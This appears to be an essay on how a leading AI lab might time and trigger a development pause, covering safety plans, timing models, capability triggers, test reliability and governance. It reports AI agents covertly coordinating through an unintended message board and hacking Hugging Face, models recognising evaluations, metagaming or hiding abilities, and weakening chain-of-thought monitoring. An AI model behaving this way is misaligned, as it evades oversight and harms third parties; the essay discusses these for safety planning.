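*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, describes how a developer could use a lead. The imagined developer, Magma, takes the danger seriously and is at or near the front. It builds more capable models as fast as it can until AI is meaningfully speeding up research on AI software. Until then, it puts most of its safety effort into warning others about the risks, protecting its systems against serious attackers and preparing to have AI do safety research. Afterwards it aims to develop AI systems trustworthy enough to take over from its human researchers, help bring about a long coordinated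 pause, or give up its own place in the race. The plan leaves little room for slowing early, because if Magma fell behind, it would have no lead to use and would lack the best models to study.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the possibilities by political will, which largely determines how much time there is for safety work. A fifth plan, E, covers the case in which almost nobody is trying.

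| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Whatever the team can find |
| E | Almost nobody | None, so the priority is to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI systems seizing control from people at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. He concluded that people working on the problem should mostly try to improve plans C and D, which makes a company's leaders and staff especially important. These are his personal estimates, and they don't isolate the effect of having more time, because a world that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend more on safety and take fewer risks in other ways.

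The invented lab has 13 weeks, or three months, which is near the bottom of the range for plan C. Under that plan, it would spend the time working quickly and somewhat roughly to make its AI systems safe enough to take over much of the safety research.

Bostrom calls this kind of pause a frontrunner "burning" its lead, and finds it relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends once a competitor catches up. This also means that a small lead allows only a short pause. If the evidence of danger is strong enough, though, the competitor may agree to stop as well, which extends the pause.

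### What a week buys at each point

Early on, the lab can do work that doesn't depend on having a dangerous model. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi, August 2026) quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic on what he would do if AI development were slower. Thomas wanted independent auditors to get plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies, society to prepare for biological attacks, and someone to work out how to govern superintelligence. All of this takes a long time and can start before a more capable model exists. He also wanted much better ways to see what is happening inside models, detailed investigations of individual incidents, and AI that does alignment research. Newer models are much more useful for that second group.

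If the lab stops early because it wrongly believes danger is close, it loses some of its lead and a good deal of credibility. Bostrom warns that people who see a pause achieve nothing will be less willing to pause later, when it would help. If the lab stops when it believes it is early but is actually close to the threshold, it has stopped at a better time than it realized.

Models near the threshold resemble the dangerous one closely enough that what researchers learn from them should mostly carry over, and a thief who steals their weights doesn't yet get the dangerous capability. But the threshold is hard to locate, and a lab that guesses wrong passes it without noticing. Something similar happened to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. For months it had been training models that coordinated through an unintended message board, and thezvi writes that the company detected this only after its agents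 had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The time available for stopping could also be very short. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, expects that once AI runs the whole research process, models will improve as much each day as they recently did in three to six months. In that case, a lab whose managers met once a week could not stop just in time. METR's estimate of roughly a twofold speed-up is much lower, but it covers a period when people still ran the process.

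After the lab has built the dangerous model, its researchers can study it directly instead of guessing what it would be like. They can run it under tight restrictions, look for the conditions in which it misbehaves, and use it to speed up their own work. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale when it delayed one model's full internal deployment.

By waiting at this point, the lab gives up its most valuable weeks. It has a model that can do most AI research and could help it pull away from its rivals, but it chooses not to use the model that way. Waiting also brings new risks, because a model can do harm before it is released. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. If the lab has underestimated the model, testing it may cause an accident, and a spy who steals the weights can use the model without waiting.

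### Amodei's argument for having waited

Amodei thinks researchers would have had little to study during a pause in 2023, which fits with what some researchers say about their own choices. Mo Bavarian, who has spent years making OpenAI's models more capable, wrote in August that working on alignment used to feel premature. Nobody knew what the eventual AGI would look like, so there was a good chance the work would be useless for it. He now considers alignment the most critical problem. Another commentator, identified only as Nick in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used to think that slowing down was pointless. He still believes that a year's pause at GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have changed nothing. But he has been shocked by how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers he knows, and he thinks an extra six months now might decide the outcome.

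Nick's point is stronger than the point about having something to study. If agents can do part of the safety research, the same number of people can get more of it done in a week of delay in 2026 than they could in a week in 2023.

However, Amodei's comparison is about research on how models behave, and a lab could have used the time in 2023 for other work. In his reply to Bavarian, thezvi argues that starting early was always valuable, since much of the work is slow and cannot be done in parallel. For example, security defences against state-backed attackers may take years, as Karnofsky feared, and a company can start on them long before its models are worth stealing. Waiting still brought some advantage in security, because AI can now help find flaws. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei said this was typical of what AI was helping companies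 find across the industry.

Models in 2028 will be even more informative than those of 2026, so a lab that considered only this would always wait to slow down. For Amodei, the limit on waiting is how soon models become dangerous. In the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei feared in September that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November, KTVU reports, he described the present as "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

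He therefore thinks that models are already worth studying but not yet too dangerous to build. The claim that they are worth studying is well supported, because researchers have a stream of real incidents to investigate. The timing of the danger rests on his forecast. If the dangerous swarm were three years away, Anthropic would be using up its lead too soon.

### MIRI's argument against waiting

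Scher and colleagues don't trust anyone to make that forecast. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover training runs for models that were unremarkable even in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

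They also expect a halt to be harder to enforce the later it comes, because chips will spread to more places, new factories will make the supply harder to monitor, and AI may start to improve itself quickly. They think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, Amodei is right that the most informative models come last, but a lab may have no safe way to study them.

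The events of 2026 support their point about unpredictability. OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face. In his post on the employees' letter, thezvi wrote that before the attack he would have called a deliberate slowdown premature, but that afterwards it looked as if OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe alignment problems. Between those two opinions, people outside OpenAI had learned more about the models, but the models themselves had not changed. A lab that plans to stop just before the threshold is relying on learning such things about its models in time.

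But this doesn't show that one lab should stop early for a few weeks. Suppose the invented lab pauses in spring, resumes, and crosses the threshold in autumn without noticing. The pause has allowed a little more safety work but done nothing to prevent the failure that worries MIRI. Only a halt that lasts until somebody has solved the alignment problem would prevent it. Scher and colleagues say such a halt could last decades and would have to cover every country, because less cautious developers would otherwise carry on. Their argument supports Greenblatt's plan A, but they acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

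A single lab can still learn from it to leave a margin for error. If the lab's best estimate is that the threshold is 12 weeks away, give or take eight, it should be ready to stop in four. It should also keep some of its lead for surprises, since a lab that has used all 13 weeks of its lead by the time it discovers a secret message board can't stop to deal with it without falling behind.

Preparation has to start now, even if the slowdown can come later. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on the tools for slowing the whole industry, but did not ask it to use them yet.

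### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's paper is the most explicit attempt to calculate the best time to launch superintelligence. He judges the timing only by its effects on people alive now. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people keep dying of disease and old age, and he assumes superintelligence could largely prevent those deaths.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. People have about 40 years left to live on average, but they would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching therefore gives people a longer life on average as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. Few people would take that bet, and his later versions allow for people caring less about the distant future and disliking large gambles.

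Next, he lets the lab wait. The chance of catastrophe starts at p and falls by the same percentage each year as safety research advances. He writes r for the speed of this fall, m₀ for the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (2.5%), and m₁ for the risk afterwards (0.07%). The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. In plain terms, it is worth waiting while another month of safety research reduces people's risk of dying in a catastrophe by more than a month of ordinary life adds to their risk of dying from something else. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

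| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The longest delay is in the middle row. If safety research is slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the lab soon has the safety results it was waiting for.

The version that matters most for a slowdown near AGI has two phases. In Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet, and safety research makes moderate progress on weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when AGI is ready to use but not yet widely deployed. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers can study the real system and get it to help them. Safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about a year. It then falls back to the Phase 1 rate for several years before becoming very slow.

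With these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years at the start of Phase 2. If the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1, it is often best to do so and reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, took from the paper that slowing might make sense at the very end but is risky.

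Bostrom also models a lab that doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The initial risk could be any of seven values, from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the lab runs a test, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The lab's best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

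The preference for a late pause depends largely on Bostrom's assumption of a windfall in safety progress once the system exists. His reasons for it are plausible and resemble what Nick and Amodei say about current models, but nobody has measured how much faster safety research would go with a real AGI. The model also has one decision-maker and no rival that could launch first. Catastrophe can happen only at launch, so the lab can study its system for a year with no chance that it escapes or is stolen. That is hard to accept after Hugging Face. If Phase 2 carried a substantial risk of its own, some of the pause would have to come before the system existed.

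*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations. When Bostrom posted it online, he wrote that he had planned a second analysis, on minimising the risk to humanity's survival, but might never finish it. That analysis would probably recommend longer waits, since extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

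Yet Bostrom's own numbers support a six-week pause. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, people have a 0.3% chance of dying of ordinary causes in that time, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points. That threshold is too high, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.09% of the world's population over six weeks. On either figure, someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should accept the pause if it removes a thirtieth of that risk. The serious objection to a short pause is that the lab's rivals may use the six weeks to build the same system with less care.

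### Does a pause only store up progress?

People who oppose pausing often say that it would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. During the pause, manufacturers would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. When training resumed, labs could use all of them at once, and the next models would be much more capable than the last ones. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems along the way.

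The objection is strongest when every lab stops training large models for a long time while chip production and research continue. If the number of chips doubles every year, labs will have eight times as many after a three-year pause, and they could then train a model at a scale they would otherwise have reached in several steps. An agreement can reduce this problem by also limiting chips and research, as Scher and colleagues propose, but those limits make it much harder to negotiate and enforce.

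When one lab stops alone, its rivals keep training and releasing models, so the public sees progress at nearly the usual pace. Six weeks of growth at the same rate would give the lab only 8% more chips. Its next model would be a slightly bigger step up from its last one, but it would not surprise people who had already seen the rivals' models.

Ideas can accumulate faster than chips, especially near AGI. If a lab pauses only pretraining, as Anthropic did, and its researchers and AI agents keep finding better training methods, it may recover much of the lost progress in the first run after the pause. That protects its lead but weakens the safety case for pausing, because staff who spent six weeks preparing for one model would get a more capable one. The lab can deal with this by setting its safety standards for the model it will actually train, and by testing that model several times during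 the run.

A lab that builds a dangerous model and keeps it secret creates another kind of overhang. Its researchers have time to adapt to the model, but nobody else does. If it studies the model for nine months and then releases it, hospitals, banks and governments face nine months of progress at once. Giving some of them early access would help, though each additional user makes it harder to keep the model secure.

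### Six weeks at the invented lab

A lab's lead, measured in weeks, is the time its nearest rival would need to reach the lab's present position. Stopping for six weeks therefore uses up six weeks of that lead whether progress is fast or slow, but the lab gives up more progress when progress is fast.

If AI has doubled the speed of research, a lab that pauses for six weeks gives up as much progress as it used to make in 12. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's speedup was 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the lost progress at about eight to 18 weeks at the old pace. The commercial loss is larger than it would have been from the same pause two years earlier, but the safety team also gets more done, provided that safety research has sped up too. If safety research is only 1.5 times as fast as before, the team does nine weeks' worth of work at the old pace during the pause. Without the pause,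 it would have done the same work while the models advanced by 12 weeks' worth of progress.

The lab also has to know whether its rival has sped up. In the table, one unit is the progress either lab used to make in a week.

| | Gap before the pause | Rival's progress in six weeks | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs at the old speed | 13 units | 6 units | 7 weeks |
| Both at double speed, current lead 13 weeks | 26 units | 12 units | 7 weeks |
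| Only the invented lab at double speed | 13 units | 6 units | 7 weeks |
| Both at double speed, but the lab is relying on an old estimate of its lead | 13 units | 12 units | Half a week |

If only the invented lab has sped up, it can pause and still recover its lead. Once it resumes, it gains one unit a week on the rival and has its old lead back in another six weeks. In the last row, the lab could overestimate its lead, because it measured that lead when both companies worked at the old speed. The rival can now cover the same distance in six and a half weeks, and the pause uses up almost all of that time. A lab near AGI should therefore re-estimate its lead just before slowing down, since a figure from even a few months earlier may be badly wrong.

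Rivals might also pause in response. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, argued in August that the situation had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to work on more capable models at a leading lab. He thought that when one lab stops, it becomes easier for the others to stop, though he added that this depends on how dangerous things are. thezvi was not yet persuaded, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. If the rival stopped for three of the six weeks, the invented lab would keep ten weeks of its lead instead of seven. The rival is more likely to stop near the threshold than early on, because its researchers will be seeing some of the same alarming behaviour in their own models.

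On this evidence, the lab should use little or none of its lead early, and should work on security and preparation during that period. It should plan its main pause for shortly before the threshold, with a margin for error, and save some weeks to study the new model before its engineers use it to build the next. With a 13-week lead, it might stop for six weeks before training, hold the finished model back for three, and keep four in reserve. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* reports that Amodei may extend Anthropic's delay if the safety work falls short, and the invented lab could use its reserve likewise. But if its lead is actually only eight weeks, the rival will overtake it during the third week of holding the model back.

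## Writing the trigger

The invented lab plans to stop for six weeks shortly before its models cross a dangerous threshold, so somebody has to recognise when that moment has come. A trigger is the written condition that obliges a lab to slow down. "We will slow down if our models become too dangerous" is a bad trigger, because two honest people can study the same model and disagree about whether it is too dangerous.

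A better trigger specifies what to measure, the threshold, who will measure it and by when, and what the lab must do if the threshold is reached. The invented lab might give an outside team 30 days with each new model. If the team can use the model to break into three of ten fully updated computer systems on an agreed list, the lab must stop pretraining the next model within two days. After the test, it would be hard to dispute whether the model had reached the threshold, even if critics thought three was the wrong number.

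### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What people measure | Who can measure it | How early it warns | How a lab can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training scale | Computing operations in a training run | The lab and its chip or cloud supplier | Before training starts | Get more ability out of each operation |
| Missing safeguards | Whether monitoring and security meet a written standard | Safety staff or an auditor | Before or during training | Lower the standard |
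| Speed of progress | How quickly successive models improve | Mostly the lab, since outsiders see only released models | After several models | Pick an index or starting date that makes the change look small |
| A dangerous ability | What a model can do in a test | The lab or outside testers | During or after training | Test half-heartedly |
| An incident | What a model did that nobody intended | Monitoring staff or the victim | After something has gone wrong | Monitor less, or blame a faulty setup |

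Laws already use thresholds based on training scale. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶, though neither requires a lab to stop there. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, then after two years a fixed limit will allow a model that would originally have needed four times as many operations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from this kind of efficiency. A trigger based on scale alone could miss that acceleration.

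A lab can try to measure the speed of progress directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. This allows an old model to be compared with a new one even if they never took the same test, and the paper reports that the method can detect rapid accelerations. If Anthropic had promised to slow down once the speed of progress doubled, METR's estimate of 1.9 times, which came from an index of this kind, would not have shown whether that point had been reached. The true figure could easily have been above two, so Anthropic would also have had to specify which end of METR's confidence interval counts.

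It's also unclear what "twice as fast" means on such a scale, because the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The essay also suggests that the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both that index and METR's measurements, could be an artefact common to the two methods. A lab can still use such a trigger if it fixes the index and baseline in advance, but it should treat the result as a reason to look more closely.

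A trigger based on missing safeguards doesn't require anyone to prove the model dangerous. One safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well this works on Astra. A lab could promise to slow down whenever its monitors catch less than a stated share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, regardless of the model's capabilities. The weakness is that the lab can change the standard, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to apply it.

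Incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss, but they come late, and a lab that doesn't look for them will find fewer. For months, nobody at OpenAI noticed the message board its models were using. An incident trigger therefore needs a minimum level of monitoring, and it should count near misses as well as harm. Otherwise a lab could carry on after its agent broke into a server, just because the server was empty. Incidents can also improve the other triggers. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had seen in practice, and found that models trained to do better on those tests behaved more safely once deployed.

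### OpenAI's finding on Astra

Most safety frameworks use tests for dangerous abilities as their main trigger, and OpenAI had to apply one to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves the Critical level in cybersecurity for models that can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

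On 7 August, after internal tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and the company paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security rules. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. It planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.

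Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave three reasons for urgency: the evidence on Astra, the Hugging Face attack, and rapid progress in the company's internal research. The framework required some of the August measures, but management seems to have decided on the wider slowdown by judging all this evidence together.

By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. The company said that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover new flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. InfoQ reports that in expert-led tests, Astra had found such flaws in a browser and in an operating system's kernel (the core program that controls the machine) and built working attacks on them.

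OpenAI could have used the wording to avoid this conclusion, by arguing that a browser and a kernel aren't "many" systems, or that the experts had given the model tools an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. It accepted the more burdensome label instead. But OpenAI made the decision itself, announced the finding together with the safeguards it considered sufficient, and began releasing the model two days later. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion on the same day if the safeguards had still been three months away.

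### When not knowing is enough

Because OpenAI's rule treated uncertainty as the trigger, precautions started when the company first had serious doubts. If the rule had required proof, OpenAI would have had no duty to act until 1 September, 25 days later, and Astra would have kept improving under the older controls in the meantime. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI also acted on uncertainty in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

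This kind of trigger also gives a lab a reason to test thoroughly, because the lab must slow down unless tests rule the danger out. If it had to slow down only when tests proved a danger, it would have a reason to test badly, since a weak test would find nothing. Even under this trigger, the lab may want tests that are easy to pass, so the trigger should specify in advance which tests count.

No test can rule out a danger completely. Unless the lab sets a limit on acceptable doubt, either every new model will set off the trigger or managers will decide each time which doubts to take seriously. The lab could ask a panel of internal and outside experts to estimate the chance that a model is past the threshold, and slow down if the median estimate is above 5%. Such estimates are rough, but they give people a number to debate before they know how much a slowdown would set the lab back.

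Doubt can also last a long time. Anthropic spent more than nine months in the grey zone that Karnofsky described, unable to show that its models were either safe or dangerous. If a lab stops completely during such a long period of doubt, it will probably resume work before it learns anything. Restrictions that it can sustain are a better response.

### Where the tests run out

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A lab that had set its trigger at 40 hours could not have used those tasks to tell whether a model had reached it.

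Every test can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues point out that a really bad model and an even worse one can both score 0% on a benchmark. Two models that solve nearly every task are also hard to tell apart. Just below the top of the range, the score may depend on very few tasks. If only five tasks in a set take longer than 16 hours, one lucky success raises the score on long tasks by 20 percentage points. Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive, because someone has to write them and skilled people have to spend days completing each one for comparison. By the time the new tasks are ready, models may already be able to solve them.

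A test can also fail because the model knows it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of both tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People did somewhat better, at about 92%. Those models are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on metagaming in evaluations and in training. Metagaming is reasoning about the test and what its graders want, which may lead a model to behave differently than it would in real use.

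Metagaming matters more for some tests than others. A model can't break into a browser by guessing what the examiner wants, so success is good evidence that it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a capable model might hold back. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence still, since a model that recognises the test can behave well until it ends. A lab can make a test more realistic, or train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task and see how far it gets. Both help, but neither proves that the ability is absent.

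### The perplexity proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on a measure that doesn't run out in this way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would promise not to exceed a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone.

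Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is the geometric average of the three probabilities. Perplexity is one divided by this average, or 4. A model that always split its probability equally between four tokens, including the correct one, would also have a perplexity of 4. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

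Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which falls from 1.39 to 0.69 in this example. The table gives OpenAI's figures for its models on internal code that they had not seen in training. The probabilities assume natural logarithms, which are usual in the field.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
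| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| A later model that Pachocki doesn't name | about 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models Pachocki expects | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last of these ranges, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks labs may not be testing for them. In mathematics, the change came suddenly once OpenAI upgraded its model. He thinks something similar could happen to research on pretraining as soon as 2027, when models might produce many new methods for making better models. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

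Perplexity has several advantages as a trigger. Researchers can calculate it throughout pretraining, so a lab could stop a run when it reached the limit, before anyone had trained the model to act as an agent. They can often predict it from smaller runs. Unlike a limit on computing operations, it accounts for efficient training methods. A model also has no obvious way to deliberately score worse, because the score is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to text, not from the text it writes.

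Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. Labs use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which has greatly increased what models can do without lowering their perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will accompany larger jumps in ability, so progress will appear to slow just when it matters most.

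The omission of later training is the most serious of these for a lab near AGI. On OpenAI's own graph, thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time, the company's models learned to reason at length and to work as agents. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Adopting a perplexity limit now would also give labs a reason to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply.

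Labs can partly solve the problem of comparing models. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the size of a model's vocabulary can by itself lower its perplexity. Suppose another model splits the three-token text above into six shorter tokens and also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The sixth root of 1/64 is 1/2, so its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte, which divides by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens and so would give the two models the same score.

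Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It could because OpenAI let it use the same test data and its model splits text the same way, which Suleyman called a special case. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but hasn't named an alternative. He adds that American securities law may make it risky for Anthropic to publish such scores before 14 December, because it has just sold shares to the public.

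Other objections concern what the score means. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's scores and its models' mathematical ability improved together, but many things were improving at the same time, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

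A lab could also cheat to avoid a limit by making its model look worse at prediction than it is, which is easier than making it look better. For example, if the shared test used computer code, the lab could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. To prevent this, an outside body would have to choose varied test data, keep it secret, and measure the model again after any training that could hide or restore an ability.

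Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal in a post for OpenAI on 30 November. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted labs to use it alongside other evaluations. Their first principle was that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Their second was that a lab should show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they think a lab should mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

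Nobody has proposed a number for the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a date, and his range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of new abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Perplexity has no human baseline, so it can't by itself express a limit relative to people. OpenAI has a measure and part of a safeguard condition, but not yet a trigger that could oblige it to stop. The proposal also calls for an agreement among labs, which is a separate problem.

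### What an alarm is worth

Whatever a lab measures, it will sometimes get the wrong answer. Suppose that 5% of new models are past a dangerous threshold, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest by mistake. Only about 32% of the test's alarms would be right, though many people would assume the figure is about 90%.

Out of 2,000 models, 100 are past the threshold and 1,900 are not. The test flags 90 of the 100 and 190 of the 1,900, so only 90 of its 280 alarms are real, or about one in three. False alarms outnumber real ones because far more models are below the threshold than past it.

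Suppose the lab gives every flagged model a second test that is equally accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first test's. It flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so a model flagged by both tests has an 81% chance of being past the threshold. If the second test doesn't flag the model, the chance falls back to 5%, where it was before any testing, so a clean second result cancels the first alarm but doesn't show that the model is safe.

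Six weeks of idle computing cost the invented lab about $1.4 billion. If we ignore the lab's other losses and assume that the pause would prevent the harm, a pause is worth its cost to society when the chance of danger multiplied by the harm exceeds this amount.

| Test results | Chance that the model is past the threshold | Harm that would justify a six-week pause | A possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
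| No alarm | 0.6% | About $240 billion | Ordinary monitoring |
| One alarm, then a clean result | 5% | $28 billion | Extra monitoring and another test later |
| One alarm, second test not yet done | 32% | $4.4 billion | Restrict the model and run the second test |
| Two alarms | 81% | $1.7 billion | Pause for six weeks |

If the second test takes a week, waiting for its result before pausing fully saves the lab a lot of time. Pausing for six weeks after every first alarm would use up 1,140 weeks on the 190 harmless models. Stopping for one week to test again, and pausing fully only after a second alarm, would use up 304. However, nine of the dangerous models would pass the second test, in addition to the ten that the first one missed. A model with mixed results should therefore stay under restrictions. If the lab could only pause or carry on, it would have to choose between pauses that are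 mostly needless and letting those nine models proceed without restrictions.

The swarm of agents that Amodei fears might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would justify pausing after one alarm even if the second test is clean. But a lab would pay for only part of that damage, so it has a reason to demand stronger evidence before pausing than the public would want. It should therefore write down how it will respond to each combination of results before it tests the model.

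OpenAI roughly followed this pattern in August and September. It restricted Astra on preliminary evidence, tested further, and confirmed the finding. But real tests are rarely independent. A model that recognises one hacking test and holds back may do the same in another, in which case the second clean result adds almost no evidence. The second test should work differently from the first, for example by having outside experts attack real software with the model's help.

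The 5% will also rise as models approach AGI, perhaps until half of new models are past the threshold. An alarm from the same test would then be right 90% of the time, but 10% of the models it cleared would be past the threshold, up from 0.6%. If models also learned to hide their abilities, so that the test caught only half of those past the threshold, that 10% would rise to 36%.

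## Who gives the order and who bears the cost

The invented lab plans to pause for six weeks if two independent tests put a model past the threshold. Somebody still has to give the order, and the engineers who run the chips need to know whose order to follow if their managers disagree. Anthropic has described its chain of command in the most detail, because before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to tell investors who controls the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less.

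### Founders, directors and trustees at Anthropic

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions under Anthropic's scaling policy, so they would normally be the ones to order a slowdown or refuse one. The board can overrule them, since a company's directors appoint and dismiss its chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the shareholders, chooses most of Anthropic's directors, using a special share that gives it votes but no profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, so a falling share price shouldn't influence them.

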